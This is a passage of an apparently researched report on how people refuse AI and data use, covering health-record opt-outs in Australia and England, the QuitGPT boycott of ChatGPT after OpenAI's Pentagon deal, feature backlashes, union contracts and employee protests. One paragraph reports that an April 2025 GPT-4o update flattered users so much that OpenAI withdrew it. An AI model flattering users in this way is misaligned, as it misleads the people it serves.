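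Australia has used both opt-in and opt-out enrolment for My Health Record, an online summary of a person's health information. The system began as opt-in in 2012, and by August 2018 only 24% of Australians had a record, according to evidence given to a parliamentary committee. The government then created a record for everyone who did not opt out during a set period. The Australian National Audit Office reports that 90.1% of Australians had a record when that period closed in January 2019. The effect of changing the default was probably even larger than the difference between these figures, because the 24% seems to include people in two trial regions whom the government had enrolled automatically.

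Opt-out rates also rose with publicity. In the 2016 trials, 1.9% of people in the two regions opted out, according to a government answer to the Australian Parliament. Nationally, 9.9% opted out, or 2,517,921 people by iTnews' count in *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*. The government twice extended the national deadline during a public argument about privacy. About 1.4 million people opted out during the extension, as SBS reported in *My Health opt-outs jump to 2.5 million*. The audit office found that awareness of the right to opt out rose from 16.5% in June 2018 to 69.2% in February 2019. If everyone who opted out knew about that right, about one in seven people who knew about it used it.

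England's National Health Service (NHS) provides better evidence about friction, the effort it takes to carry out a choice. Its national data opt-out stops the use of confidential patient information for research and planning, with some exceptions. A separate GP opt-out stops a patient's family doctor from sharing their record for those purposes. Patients could once register both opt-outs for a whole family on one paper form. medConfidential (2026), a patient privacy campaign group, says this became a process of three or more steps in 2018. Adults had to use a website for one opt-out and a paper form for the other, and children under 13 needed a separate form.

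In 2021 the NHS announced plans to collect records from family doctors on a large scale, and many patients objected. According to medConfidential, the GP opt-out was the one that would have kept their records out, but NHS England clearly signposted only the national one. The national rate more than doubled, from 2.2% to about 5.4%, while the GP rate rose by only about a quarter, from 2.59% to 3.3%. Both groups of patients were reacting to the same plan, so much of the difference probably came from which opt-out they could find. (A health minister's letter puts the earlier national rate below 1%, but medConfidential's figure fits better with the 1.6 million opt-outs that the NHS had recorded by July 2018.)

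### What a low rate proves

On 31 May 2026 England's national opt-out rate was 5.62%, but this doesn't mean that the other 94% or so of patients are content for researchers and planners to use their data. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a survey of 1,279 UK adults that same month, found that 27% thought they had opted out, 36% did not know they could, and 21% were unsure. The survey covered the whole UK and the official rate only England, but that can't account for the gap between 27% and 5.62%. Most of the people who believe they have opted out are probably mistaken, and their data is still in use.

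Polls that describe the system and ask people what they would do give higher figures still. According to medConfidential, the share who would opt out has risen from about 40% in 2014 to nearly 50%. Such polls probably overstate how many people would act, since saying yes to an interviewer takes no effort. The official rate understates how many people object, because it counts only those who heard about the opt-out, cared enough to use it and completed the process. The share who object is probably between the two.

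Opting out does not always mean opposition, either. In the same survey, 42% of those who said they had opted out supported using patient data to develop digital tools, compared with 35% of all respondents. They were also more confident than average that the NHS keeps data safe. Many of them had probably not actually opted out, so these answers describe people who believe they have. Understanding Patient Data interprets their answers as caution and a wish for control.

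Even a completed opt-out may not apply to the system a person objects to. The American software company Palantir supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which links information such as waiting lists and theatre schedules across hospitals. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the minister, James Frith, told MPs in a letter that about 60,000 more people had registered national opt-outs in four months. He attributed the rise to media interest and worried that mistrust of Palantir would make patients less willing to share data. Yet the National Data Guardian, England's independent adviser on health data, had explained in a statement that the national opt-out did not apply to the platform, because the NHS was using it only to support care. The Guardian removed that passage in July 2026 as outside the statement's scope.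 Anyone who opted out to keep their records away from Palantir may therefore have withdrawn them from medical research while leaving them on the platform.

Some patients have since used the broader right in Article 21. In *Palantir NHS data platform*, Stanciuc reports that the campaign group 38 Degrees coordinated objections from more than 44,000 people to the platform's use of their records. NHS England said that it would respond under data protection law and that suppliers cannot use the data for their own purposes. According to the campaign group EveryDoctor in *Palantir and the NHS*, the government extended Palantir's contract in November 2026 to run until March 2029 while it seeks new bids.

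A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence that people agree, and whether staying in counts as tacit consent is a separate philosophical question. The rate is better evidence when people know about the choice, can make it easily and get the result they expect. Australia, where 9.9% opted out, met these conditions better than England, where 5.62% did, but about three in ten people in Australia still did not know they could opt out when the period ended.

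### People who limit their use

Many people cut back on AI without filling in any form, so official opt-out rates miss them. In June 2026 the polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% deliberately limit their use of AI. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance, chosen by 29%, followed by a preference for their current way of working, at 22%. The university attributes the limiting "largely" to privacy and security, which somewhat overstates the 29% result.

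Limiting AI use is much broader than refusing it altogether, and includes a solicitor who uses a chatbot every day but never shows it a client's file. The Office for National Statistics asked a different question in the same month and found that 33% of adults in Great Britain had not knowingly used AI in the past year (*Public opinions and social trends*, 2026). This group includes people who refuse AI, people who have no interest in it and people who used it without realising.

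Generation Z, the youngest adults in the King's survey, were more likely than Millennials or Baby Boomers to use AI regularly, and also more likely to limit their use. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) found that Generation Z were overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use AI, so lack of skill does not explain this pattern. One likely reason is that frequent users have more use to cut back. They may also have seen more of AI's mistakes. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but it counts against the assumption, which Stilgoe attributes to technology companies, that people who know a technology best will like it most.

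70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI altogether, even if they wanted to. Presumably few had tried, but their pessimism is reasonable, because people can change the settings on their own phones but have no control over the software that a bank, an employer or a hospital uses. Many also lack the information to choose well. Seven in ten UK adults know little or nothing about how AI systems are trained, according to the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*.

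### Inference about people who opted out

A successful opt-out from training still leaves a person exposed to what a model has learned from everyone else. Suppose a health service holds a million patients' records and 5% of the patients withdraw theirs. Researchers train a model on the other 950,000 to predict diabetes from age, weight and family history. If the people who left resemble those who stayed, the withdrawals increase statistical error by less than 3%, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. A 58-year-old woman who withdrew her record later applies for life insurance and gives her age, weight and family history. The insurer's copy of the model can estimate her diabetes risk about as well as anyone else's, although it has never processed her medical record.

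The result changes somewhat if the people who leave differ from those who stay. If 14% of those who leave have diabetes, against 10% of those who stay, the remaining records would put the overall rate at 10% when the true figure is 10.2%. The model might underestimate the risk for those who left, but it would still produce a prediction for each of them. Withdrawal would damage the model far more if most members of a small group left, because its predictions about that group could become unreliable. That could harm the group's members if a hospital used the model to decide whom to screen.

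Some people don't think such inferences violate the opt-out. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who helped develop a mathematical definition of privacy, gives the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but it would have risen whether or not he took part. On this view, the insurer has learned something about smokers in general, and the study has not breached his privacy. His complaint is about how the insurer uses the knowledge. The rights over automated decisions can sometimes address that, but a training opt-out can't.

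An opt-out protects the person's own record. If a developer never receives the record, the developer's staff cannot misuse it and a model cannot memorise and repeat it. But this protection usually starts late. CPRD, a large British research database, receives no new data about patients after they opt out, according to Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*. This implies that CPRD can keep the data it already has.

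The small number of opt-outs also limits their leverage. medConfidential argues that opt-outs have had no material effect on research, and notes that opt-out rates are much the same in rich and poor areas. The group has an interest in this conclusion, and its case rests partly on the absence of published evidence of harm. But if it is right, researchers have little reason to resent opt-outs, which also put little pressure on developers. Frith's warning that the government's health plan might fail "if patients stop sharing their data" assumes that far more than 5% would opt out.

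### The case for opt-outs

Opt-outs suit a public that disagrees about AI. In the ONS survey, 36% of adults thought AI would benefit them and 27% thought it would not, so either a ban or compulsory participation would override one of these groups. People also draw distinctions that a single public decision would miss. In a survey by Understanding Patient Data, 89% of respondents were comfortable with the use of their own health data, but 49% said it depended on the situation.

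An opt-in would also respect these differences, and it would protect people who never hear about the choice. But it leaves out many willing people who never get round to joining. My Health Record attracted few users in its opt-in years, and a body representing health workers told the Australian committee that the system became much more useful as more people joined. The argument for an opt-out is therefore stronger in cases like this, where wide participation helps patients themselves. It is harder to make for a company that trains a commercial chatbot on people's posts, since most of those people gain little from being included by default.

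A reliable opt-out can also help the people who run a system. medConfidential suggests that if patients could fully withdraw from research and planning, using everyone else's data would be uncontroversial. Patients would have to trust that their data would not be used after they opted out. The group complains that a project begun in 2023 fed GP records, which the NHS had collected only for use in the pandemic, into an AI model. That dataset excluded patients with a GP opt-out but included those who had only the national opt-out.

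Opt-outs are also easier to reverse than bans or boycotts. Australians who missed the opt-out deadline could still cancel their records, and about 300,000 had done so by February 2019, according to The New Daily's *My Health Record opt-outs top 2.5 million* (2019). A change in the law in late 2018 required the government to delete cancelled records permanently. SBS's *MyHealth opt-in and opt-out rates level* reports that, after the deadline, nearly as many Australians were opting back in as were leaving.

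## Consumer boycotts and product backlash

People who opt out mostly want to protect their own data or choices, while people who join a boycott want a company to change what it does for everyone. Consumers can refuse one company, one feature or AI as a whole. A customer who leaves one chatbot for its rival is objecting to a company's conduct, which the company can change. Someone who hates a single feature may be satisfied with a way to turn it off. A person who wants no AI at all is harder to satisfy, because an AI company can't meet that demand and stay in business.

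### The QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT asks people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The campaign began in early 2026 with a complaint about political donations. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. The organisers also objected that the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. At that stage about 17,000 people had made a pledge on the campaign's website, although the organisers claimed 700,000 supporters, according to Futurism.

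The campaign grew much faster after a dispute over military AI. In late February Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, citing the risks of mass surveillance of Americans and of fully autonomous weapons. Trump said he would order federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours after the talks broke down, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would supply models for the military's classified networks, as Farrant recounts in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*.

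OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms of its deal with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department could use the models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said the deal ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and have its own engineers involved.

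Critics focused on surveillance. The contract restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that the original wording left the military free to use location, web browsing and financial records, which American agencies can buy from commercial brokers. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced an amendment stating that the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. Military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. According to Axios, the two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet signed it.

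### What the numbers measure

The most quoted figure comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times the previous day's level. The firm did not publish the underlying number of uninstalls. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous 30 days.

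Deleting an app doesn't normally cancel the subscription. Many people who deleted the ChatGPT app had probably never paid for it, and some may have kept using the website. Some subscribers may have cancelled but left the app on their phones.

Lee's other figures show how much use of the two apps in the United States changed from one day to the next that weekend.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
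|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Part of ChatGPT's drop in daily users was probably due to the weekend, since many people use it for work or study. Its US daily users were down only 2% from the previous week.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gained new users on the Friday, before most people could have heard about OpenAI's deal. Some of them were probably rewarding Anthropic for its refusal, a practice marketing researchers call a "buycott". Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But it had already climbed from 124th place in late January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, so the Pentagon dispute explains only the last part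 of its rise. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

The campaign's own count rose from 1.5 million on 2 March to 2.5 million later that week, but it covers much more than lost customers. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that it included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, so it could include people who kept using ChatGPT. The organisers also drew partly on app usage data, according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*.

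Journalists often mistook the count for the number of cancellations. In MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, a writer who had cancelled her subscription described herself as one of 1.5 million people who had done so. Psst.org, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in technology companies, made a similar mistake in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the organisers. Its introduction credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel, but the organisers estimated that they had caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org had not verified that estimate.

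Even if all 2.5 million actions had been cancellations, they would have amounted to about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Most of those users paid nothing, so the financial damage is better measured against paying subscribers. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers on 27 February, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). The organisers' figure of 200,000 cancellations would be about 0.4% of them. At $20 a month each, those cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or about 0.2% of its annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year), which had just passed $25 billion.

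The financial effect of losing free users is less clear. Each one uses computing power that OpenAI pays for, so OpenAI saves money when one leaves. But free users also see advertisements, which were bringing in $1 billion a year within 200 days of their launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

### Whom the amendment answered

OpenAI changed its contract too soon for lost subscriptions to have done it much financial harm. Axios attributes the change to "widespread backlash" and reports that Altman himself approached Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to rework the terms. Altman also spent part of the weekend answering questions on X. These details suggest that OpenAI was worried about its reputation.

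OpenAI was also worried about its staff. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* notes that Altman announced the new wording in a memo to employees before he posted it publicly. In the memo, he admitted that the company had rushed the deal, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Townhall mentions that almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter about the dispute. The Decoder credits both the employees who questioned the deal and the users who left for Claude.

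The role of politicians is harder to determine. Axios mentions no demand from members of Congress, though the government was the other party to the contract and had to accept the change. It gave up little by doing so, because Pentagon officials had insisted all along that they did not intend to spy on Americans. Employees and customers were complaining about the same thing on the same weekend, and no public evidence shows how much influence each group had. The cancellations probably mattered mainly because news of them made the employees' complaint harder to dismiss.

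The amendment met only part of the campaign's demands. QuitGPT wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. It also wanted the company to bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The new wording dealt only with surveillance, and critics doubted that it resolved that issue. Tech Policy Press asked whether a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance would cover Americans whose details turned up incidentally in a large dataset. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations raised more questions about how far the company would go to please the government.

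People outside the United States gained nothing from a clause that protects Americans. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that the biggest losers were "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones". Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned because OpenAI announced the deal before defining guardrails, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI turmoil raises reputational stakes for brands*.

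The boycott was also inconsistent about military AI. The organisers told Psst.org that they were "not an anti-AI movement", and their website recommended several other chatbots, including Google's Gemini. Farrant describes Anthropic as the last major AI firm yet to supply a new internal military network, so customers who left ChatGPT for Gemini because of the Pentagon deal had moved to another Pentagon supplier.

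### Usage and revenue since the boycott

ChatGPT kept growing. It had 900 million weekly users in late February, passed a billion in the middle of the year and had about 1.2 billion by early December. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, as Palazzolo and Woo report in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. The boycott can't explain why OpenAI missed that target, because the deadline passed before the boycott took off. CTV News cites stronger competition.

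The number of paying subscribers also rose, to more than 100 million. In *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, Faisal (2026) warns against reading this as a doubling since February, because the earlier figure of 50 million covered only consumers and the new one includes business plans. Annualised revenue, which is easier to compare, rose from $25 billion in February to $50 billion at the end of November.

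OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that November revenue was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the disappointing launch of its GPT-6.2 model. The timing supports their explanation, since revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, well after the boycott's peak.

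These figures rule out a large, lasting loss of customers, but OpenAI might have grown slightly faster without the campaign. Nobody has published an estimate of the difference. Some customers who left may have come back. Switching to Claude or Gemini took business from OpenAI without reducing the use of AI.

### Features that companies changed

Complaints about a single feature have often produced quicker and clearer results. The best-known case is Recall, which Microsoft announced in May 2024 for a new line of Windows computers. It took a screenshot every few seconds and built a searchable record of what the user had seen. Microsoft stressed that the record stayed on the computer, but security researchers who tried early versions found that Recall stored the text from the screenshots in an unencrypted database. Malicious software running on the computer could copy months of someone's messages,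 passwords and bank details.

On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that it would encrypt the database and ask for a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. A week later, days before the computers launched, it pulled the feature from the launch. Testers received a revised version in November, and Microsoft released it more widely in April 2025 as an opt-in feature that users could also remove. The backlash delayed Recall by about ten months and changed its default setting.

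Some objections to Recall remained after Microsoft redesigned it. A person who never turns Recall on can still appear in screenshots it takes on a friend's computer. In response, the encrypted messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows version by default in May 2025. The web browser Brave began keeping its pages out of Recall two months later. Both developers opted out on behalf of their users, most of whom would never have found the setting themselves.

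In December 2024 one of Apple's AI summaries of news alerts falsely told iPhone users, under the BBC's name, that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025. It brought them back later that year with a warning and let users choose whether to receive them. The decisive complaint came from a publisher whose reputation was at stake, so the case is weak evidence of consumer power.

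OpenAI has reversed itself more than once over GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) gives a timeline in its appendix. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users so much that many called it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users who missed the old model's personality protested. The company restored GPT-4o almost immediately, but only for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite renewed protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

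In August 2025, users rejected a replacement for an AI product because they were attached to the existing one. Other backlashes have also come from people who want more from AI. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which tracks how Reddit users respond to new chatbot versions, identifies Claude 4.1 as the only Anthropic release that was received badly. One of the themes in the discussion was a new weekly usage limit. Angry posts about an AI product are therefore not necessarily a sign of resistance to AI.

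Microsoft's Recall and OpenAI's flattering update had specific faults that the companies could fix without giving up much they valued. Microsoft could encrypt a database, change a default setting and still sell the computers. OpenAI had no commercial reason to keep a version that annoyed its customers. QuitGPT's demands about political donations and weapons would have been harder to meet, and OpenAI gave way on the point where its customer, the Pentagon, had least to lose.

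### What makes boycotts work

Research on older boycotts helps explain how a campaign with so little effect on sales could still influence a company. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. Between a quarter and a third of the companies made some concession. King found that media attention made a concession more likely, and that companies were more vulnerable if their reputation was already declining. In a related study, he found that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national coverage. He argues that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation, and that the number of people who stop buying matters much less.

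King's sample includes only boycotts reported in a national newspaper, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably much lower. Companies may also have conceded for the same reasons that attracted journalists, such as a scandal.

A company under threat can try to repair its image without conceding anything. McDonnell and King (2013) found that companies publicised more of their good works after a boycott, especially if the boycott had received a lot of media coverage. It is therefore important to check what a company changed. OpenAI's amendment changed the text of a contract, which is more substantial than issuing a press release, but outsiders have little way of knowing how the military uses the models.

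Lost sales sometimes matter. In 2011 Israelis used Facebook to organise a boycott of cottage cheese after its price rose steeply. Producers cut the price by roughly a quarter almost immediately. The economists Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel estimated that sales would have been about 30% higher without the boycott. In 2023 American conservatives boycotted the beer Bud Light over a promotion with a transgender influencer. Sales fell by more than a quarter over the following months and did not quickly recover. In both cases, shoppers could easily do without the product or buy something similar.

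Chatbots share some of these features. The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted QuitGPT, argues that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he points out that cancelling takes ten seconds and that OpenAI was already losing money and market share. ChatGPT is vulnerable to a boycott because its customers can switch to a rival of similar quality in minutes. Yet far fewer of them left than stopped buying Bud Light. Beer drinkers may feel more pressure because other people see what they choose in bars and shops, while a chatbot subscription is private. Leaving ChatGPT also means giving up saved conversations and habits, although Anthropic had just made it easier to import a chatbot's stored memories into Claude.

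In June, Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed paperwork for a possible public share offering. By then the campaign's count had reached four million. A company considering a share offering needs investors, advertisers and skilled employees to think well of it, even if few customers leave.

Institutional customers can also exert more pressure per person than individuals. QuitGPT's organisers say that one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over a million dollars a year. OpenAI would lose about a million dollars a year if 4,200 individual subscribers cancelled $20-a-month plans. The university's contract will be cancelled only if the signatures persuade the people who control its budget.

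### Boycotting AI altogether

Some campaigners want people to give up generative AI entirely. In July 2026 nearly 150 French public figures called for a boycott, including the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, the novelist Hervé Le Tellier and the comics artist Enki Bilal. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) summarises their reasons as the use of creative works without consent, environmental damage and increasingly insecure creative jobs. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude would address none of these objections, because they concern practices common across the industry.

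In September the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI on safety grounds. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that the leading AI companies are doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government have a serious plan for the risks. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Such a danger would threaten people whether or not they use AI, so abstaining wouldn't protect them. The boycott could reduce the risk only if it cut the companies' revenue enough to slow them down, or persuaded governments to act.

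Neither appeal has visibly reduced the use of AI. ChatGPT gained roughly 200 million weekly users between the middle of the year and December. The French appeal could have reduced use in France without showing in the global total, but the reduction would have to be very large to matter to a company with customers worldwide.

A boycott of the whole category also lacks several advantages that QuitGPT had. Its supporters have no rival chatbot to move to, so they give up more by taking part. It targets dozens of companies at once, and each can expect the others to continue if it gives way. Clubic adds that the AI in search engines, customer service and workplace software is harder to avoid than a chatbot. Businesses also account for much of the demand for AI, so an employee who supports the boycott at home may have to use the same model at work. Corporate customers provided 40% of OpenAI's revenue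 in 2026, and the company expected their share to reach half by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*.

Adoption figures are strong evidence that consumers are not abandoning AI, but they are a much weaker guide to how many people object to it, since they include reluctant users. The number of users can also rise while refusal rises, because most of the world's population has yet to start using ChatGPT and newcomers can easily outnumber those who leave.

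An intermediary that decides what to offer many customers can refuse a whole category of product more easily than the customers can, as British supermarkets did with genetically modified ingredients. In January 2026 the music shop Bandcamp banned recordings made wholly or largely with AI, so its customers did not have to organise a boycott or work out which songs were AI-generated. People could still make such music and release it on larger streaming services.

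## Withholding work and data

Suppliers who stop work can hurt a company more than customers who leave, because the company may have nothing to sell to its remaining customers. The people who cancelled ChatGPT during the QuitGPT boycott cost OpenAI little more than their own subscription fees. The 11,500 film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 left American studios without new scripts, which actors, camera crews and set builders need for most of their work.

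The economist Alfred Marshall explained this kind of leverage in 1890 with the example of plasterers. Plastering is a small part of the cost of a house, but the builder can't finish without it, and would probably pay the plasterers more rather than leave the house empty. They lose this leverage if the builder can hire other plasterers or put up panels instead, and they can't withhold work they have already done.

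People who supply AI companies with work or data face the same limits. An engineer in the middle of a project is hard to replace at short notice. But a developer that copied an illustrator's pictures in 2022 already has them, and it can train on millions of others if she withholds her next one.

### The Hollywood writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, was on strike from 2 May to 27 September 2023. Pay from streaming was the main issue, but AI became a prominent one. The union had asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody would train AI on its members' work. The studios rejected this and offered an annual meeting about technology.

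WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the union's eastern branch, lists the terms the strike won, which go far beyond a meeting. Under the contract, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the term for the scripts and outlines that earn writers pay and credit. If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated text, it can't use that text to reduce the writer's pay, credit or "separated rights", the further rights that go to whoever originates a story. This prevents a studio from generating a poor screenplay and paying someone only the rewrite rate to fix it. The studio has to treat that person as the screenplay's first writer.

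Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. The company must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. The studios also agreed to meet the union to discuss how they use and plan to use AI. On training, the union kept only the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaches the contract or the law.

The writers therefore got most of what they wanted on pay and credit, but very little on training. The contract doesn't stop a studio from generating scripts, though it removes much of the saving if the studio then needs a human writer. It also binds only the companies that signed it, and AI developers did not sign. In December 2024 the union wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work.

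Several things gave the writers leverage in 2023. The chatbots of the time could not write a script worth filming, so the studios had no substitute. Actors went on strike in July, which shut down most productions that already had scripts. The AI terms were also fairly easy for the studios to concede, since they restricted something hardly any studio was doing yet.

The 2026 contract changed little. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps all the 2023 protections and requires a company to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then request a discussion, including about payment, but the summary mentions no right to be paid. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* cites people familiar with the talks as saying the studios did not want to set any payment for such licences in this round. The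 A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that licensing scripts for training had become only slightly more onerous. The union's top priority was its health fund, which expects at least $321 million in extra contributions.

Actors approved a new contract in June 2026 that their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers created by AI. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that a strike never seemed likely and that about 19% of eligible members voted. Of those who voted, 91.42% were in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

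Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the longer term to the actors for stability, and the union agreed once the studios offered its members enough in return. Such contracts normally bar strikes while in force, so the writers have probably given up their strongest form of refusal until May 2030. If AI can write a usable script by then, a strike will cost the studios less than the 2023 strike did.

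### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

Google employees have protested against two government contracts, with opposite results. One was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract, and the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Pi and colleagues credit the protests with halting Google's involvement, although Google finished the work it had agreed to do and the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

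Project Nimbus is a 2021 agreement under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees of both companies published a letter against it that October. In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California, and Google dismissed about 50 people. Google has kept the contract and says the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses.

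| | Project Maven | Project Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | US Department of Defense | Israeli government |
| Value | About $9 million, as managers told staff | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon |
| Google's part | Image analysis that needed AI specialists | Mostly standard cloud services |
| Way out | Let the contract expire in 2019 | Break the contract |
| Google's response to protest | Did not renew | Dismissed protesters and continued |

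The contract terms probably explain much of the difference. Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the Nimbus contract barred either company from shutting down its services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that these terms would prevent the companies from pulling out under pressure from a boycott.

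The protesters' work mattered too. Maven depended on AI specialists, whom every large technology company was trying to hire in 2018, so a dozen resignations and the threat of more put real pressure on Google. Most of the people who objected to Nimbus did not run it, and Google could sell the same cloud services without them. By 2024 the company had also cut 12,000 jobs, which weakened any threat to resign. Two cases are not enough to determine which of these factors mattered most. Money alone is not a convincing explanation because, according to internal emails, Maven was expected to grow to far more than $9 million.

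The Maven protesters' gains did not last. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tried to prevent the deal by lobbying senior managers and making it more difficult for Google internally. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* says that managers insisted the company would not cave in, and that it then quietly signed.

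In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, had resigned over the company's military contracts. She had been working on ways to reduce electricity grids' energy use, so her resignation deprived Google of climate research but did not affect its military work. She had some influence as a critic, since Breese credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

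### Artists who abstain

Most visual artists have no union contract to rely on. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026). Of those surveyed, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 92% strongly disliked it. Some had tried image generators early on and stopped because the results were unusable or because they learned that developers had taken artists' work without permission.

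These percentages are probably too high for artists in general. The researchers recruited largely through the first author's social networks and described the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which would have attracted people with strong feelings. The answers are more useful for showing what happens to artists who abstain.

Roughly a third of the artists said their superiors or clients encouraged AI use, a third said they discouraged it, and the rest said neither. Artists who reported encouragement tended to have formal jobs. One artist's boss told staff they needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future in the company, although every department using it had found that it did some things much worse. Those who reported discouragement were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with clients, many of whom worried about copyright, quality or their own reputation. An illustrator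 found publishers strict about keeping AI out and advertisers much less so.

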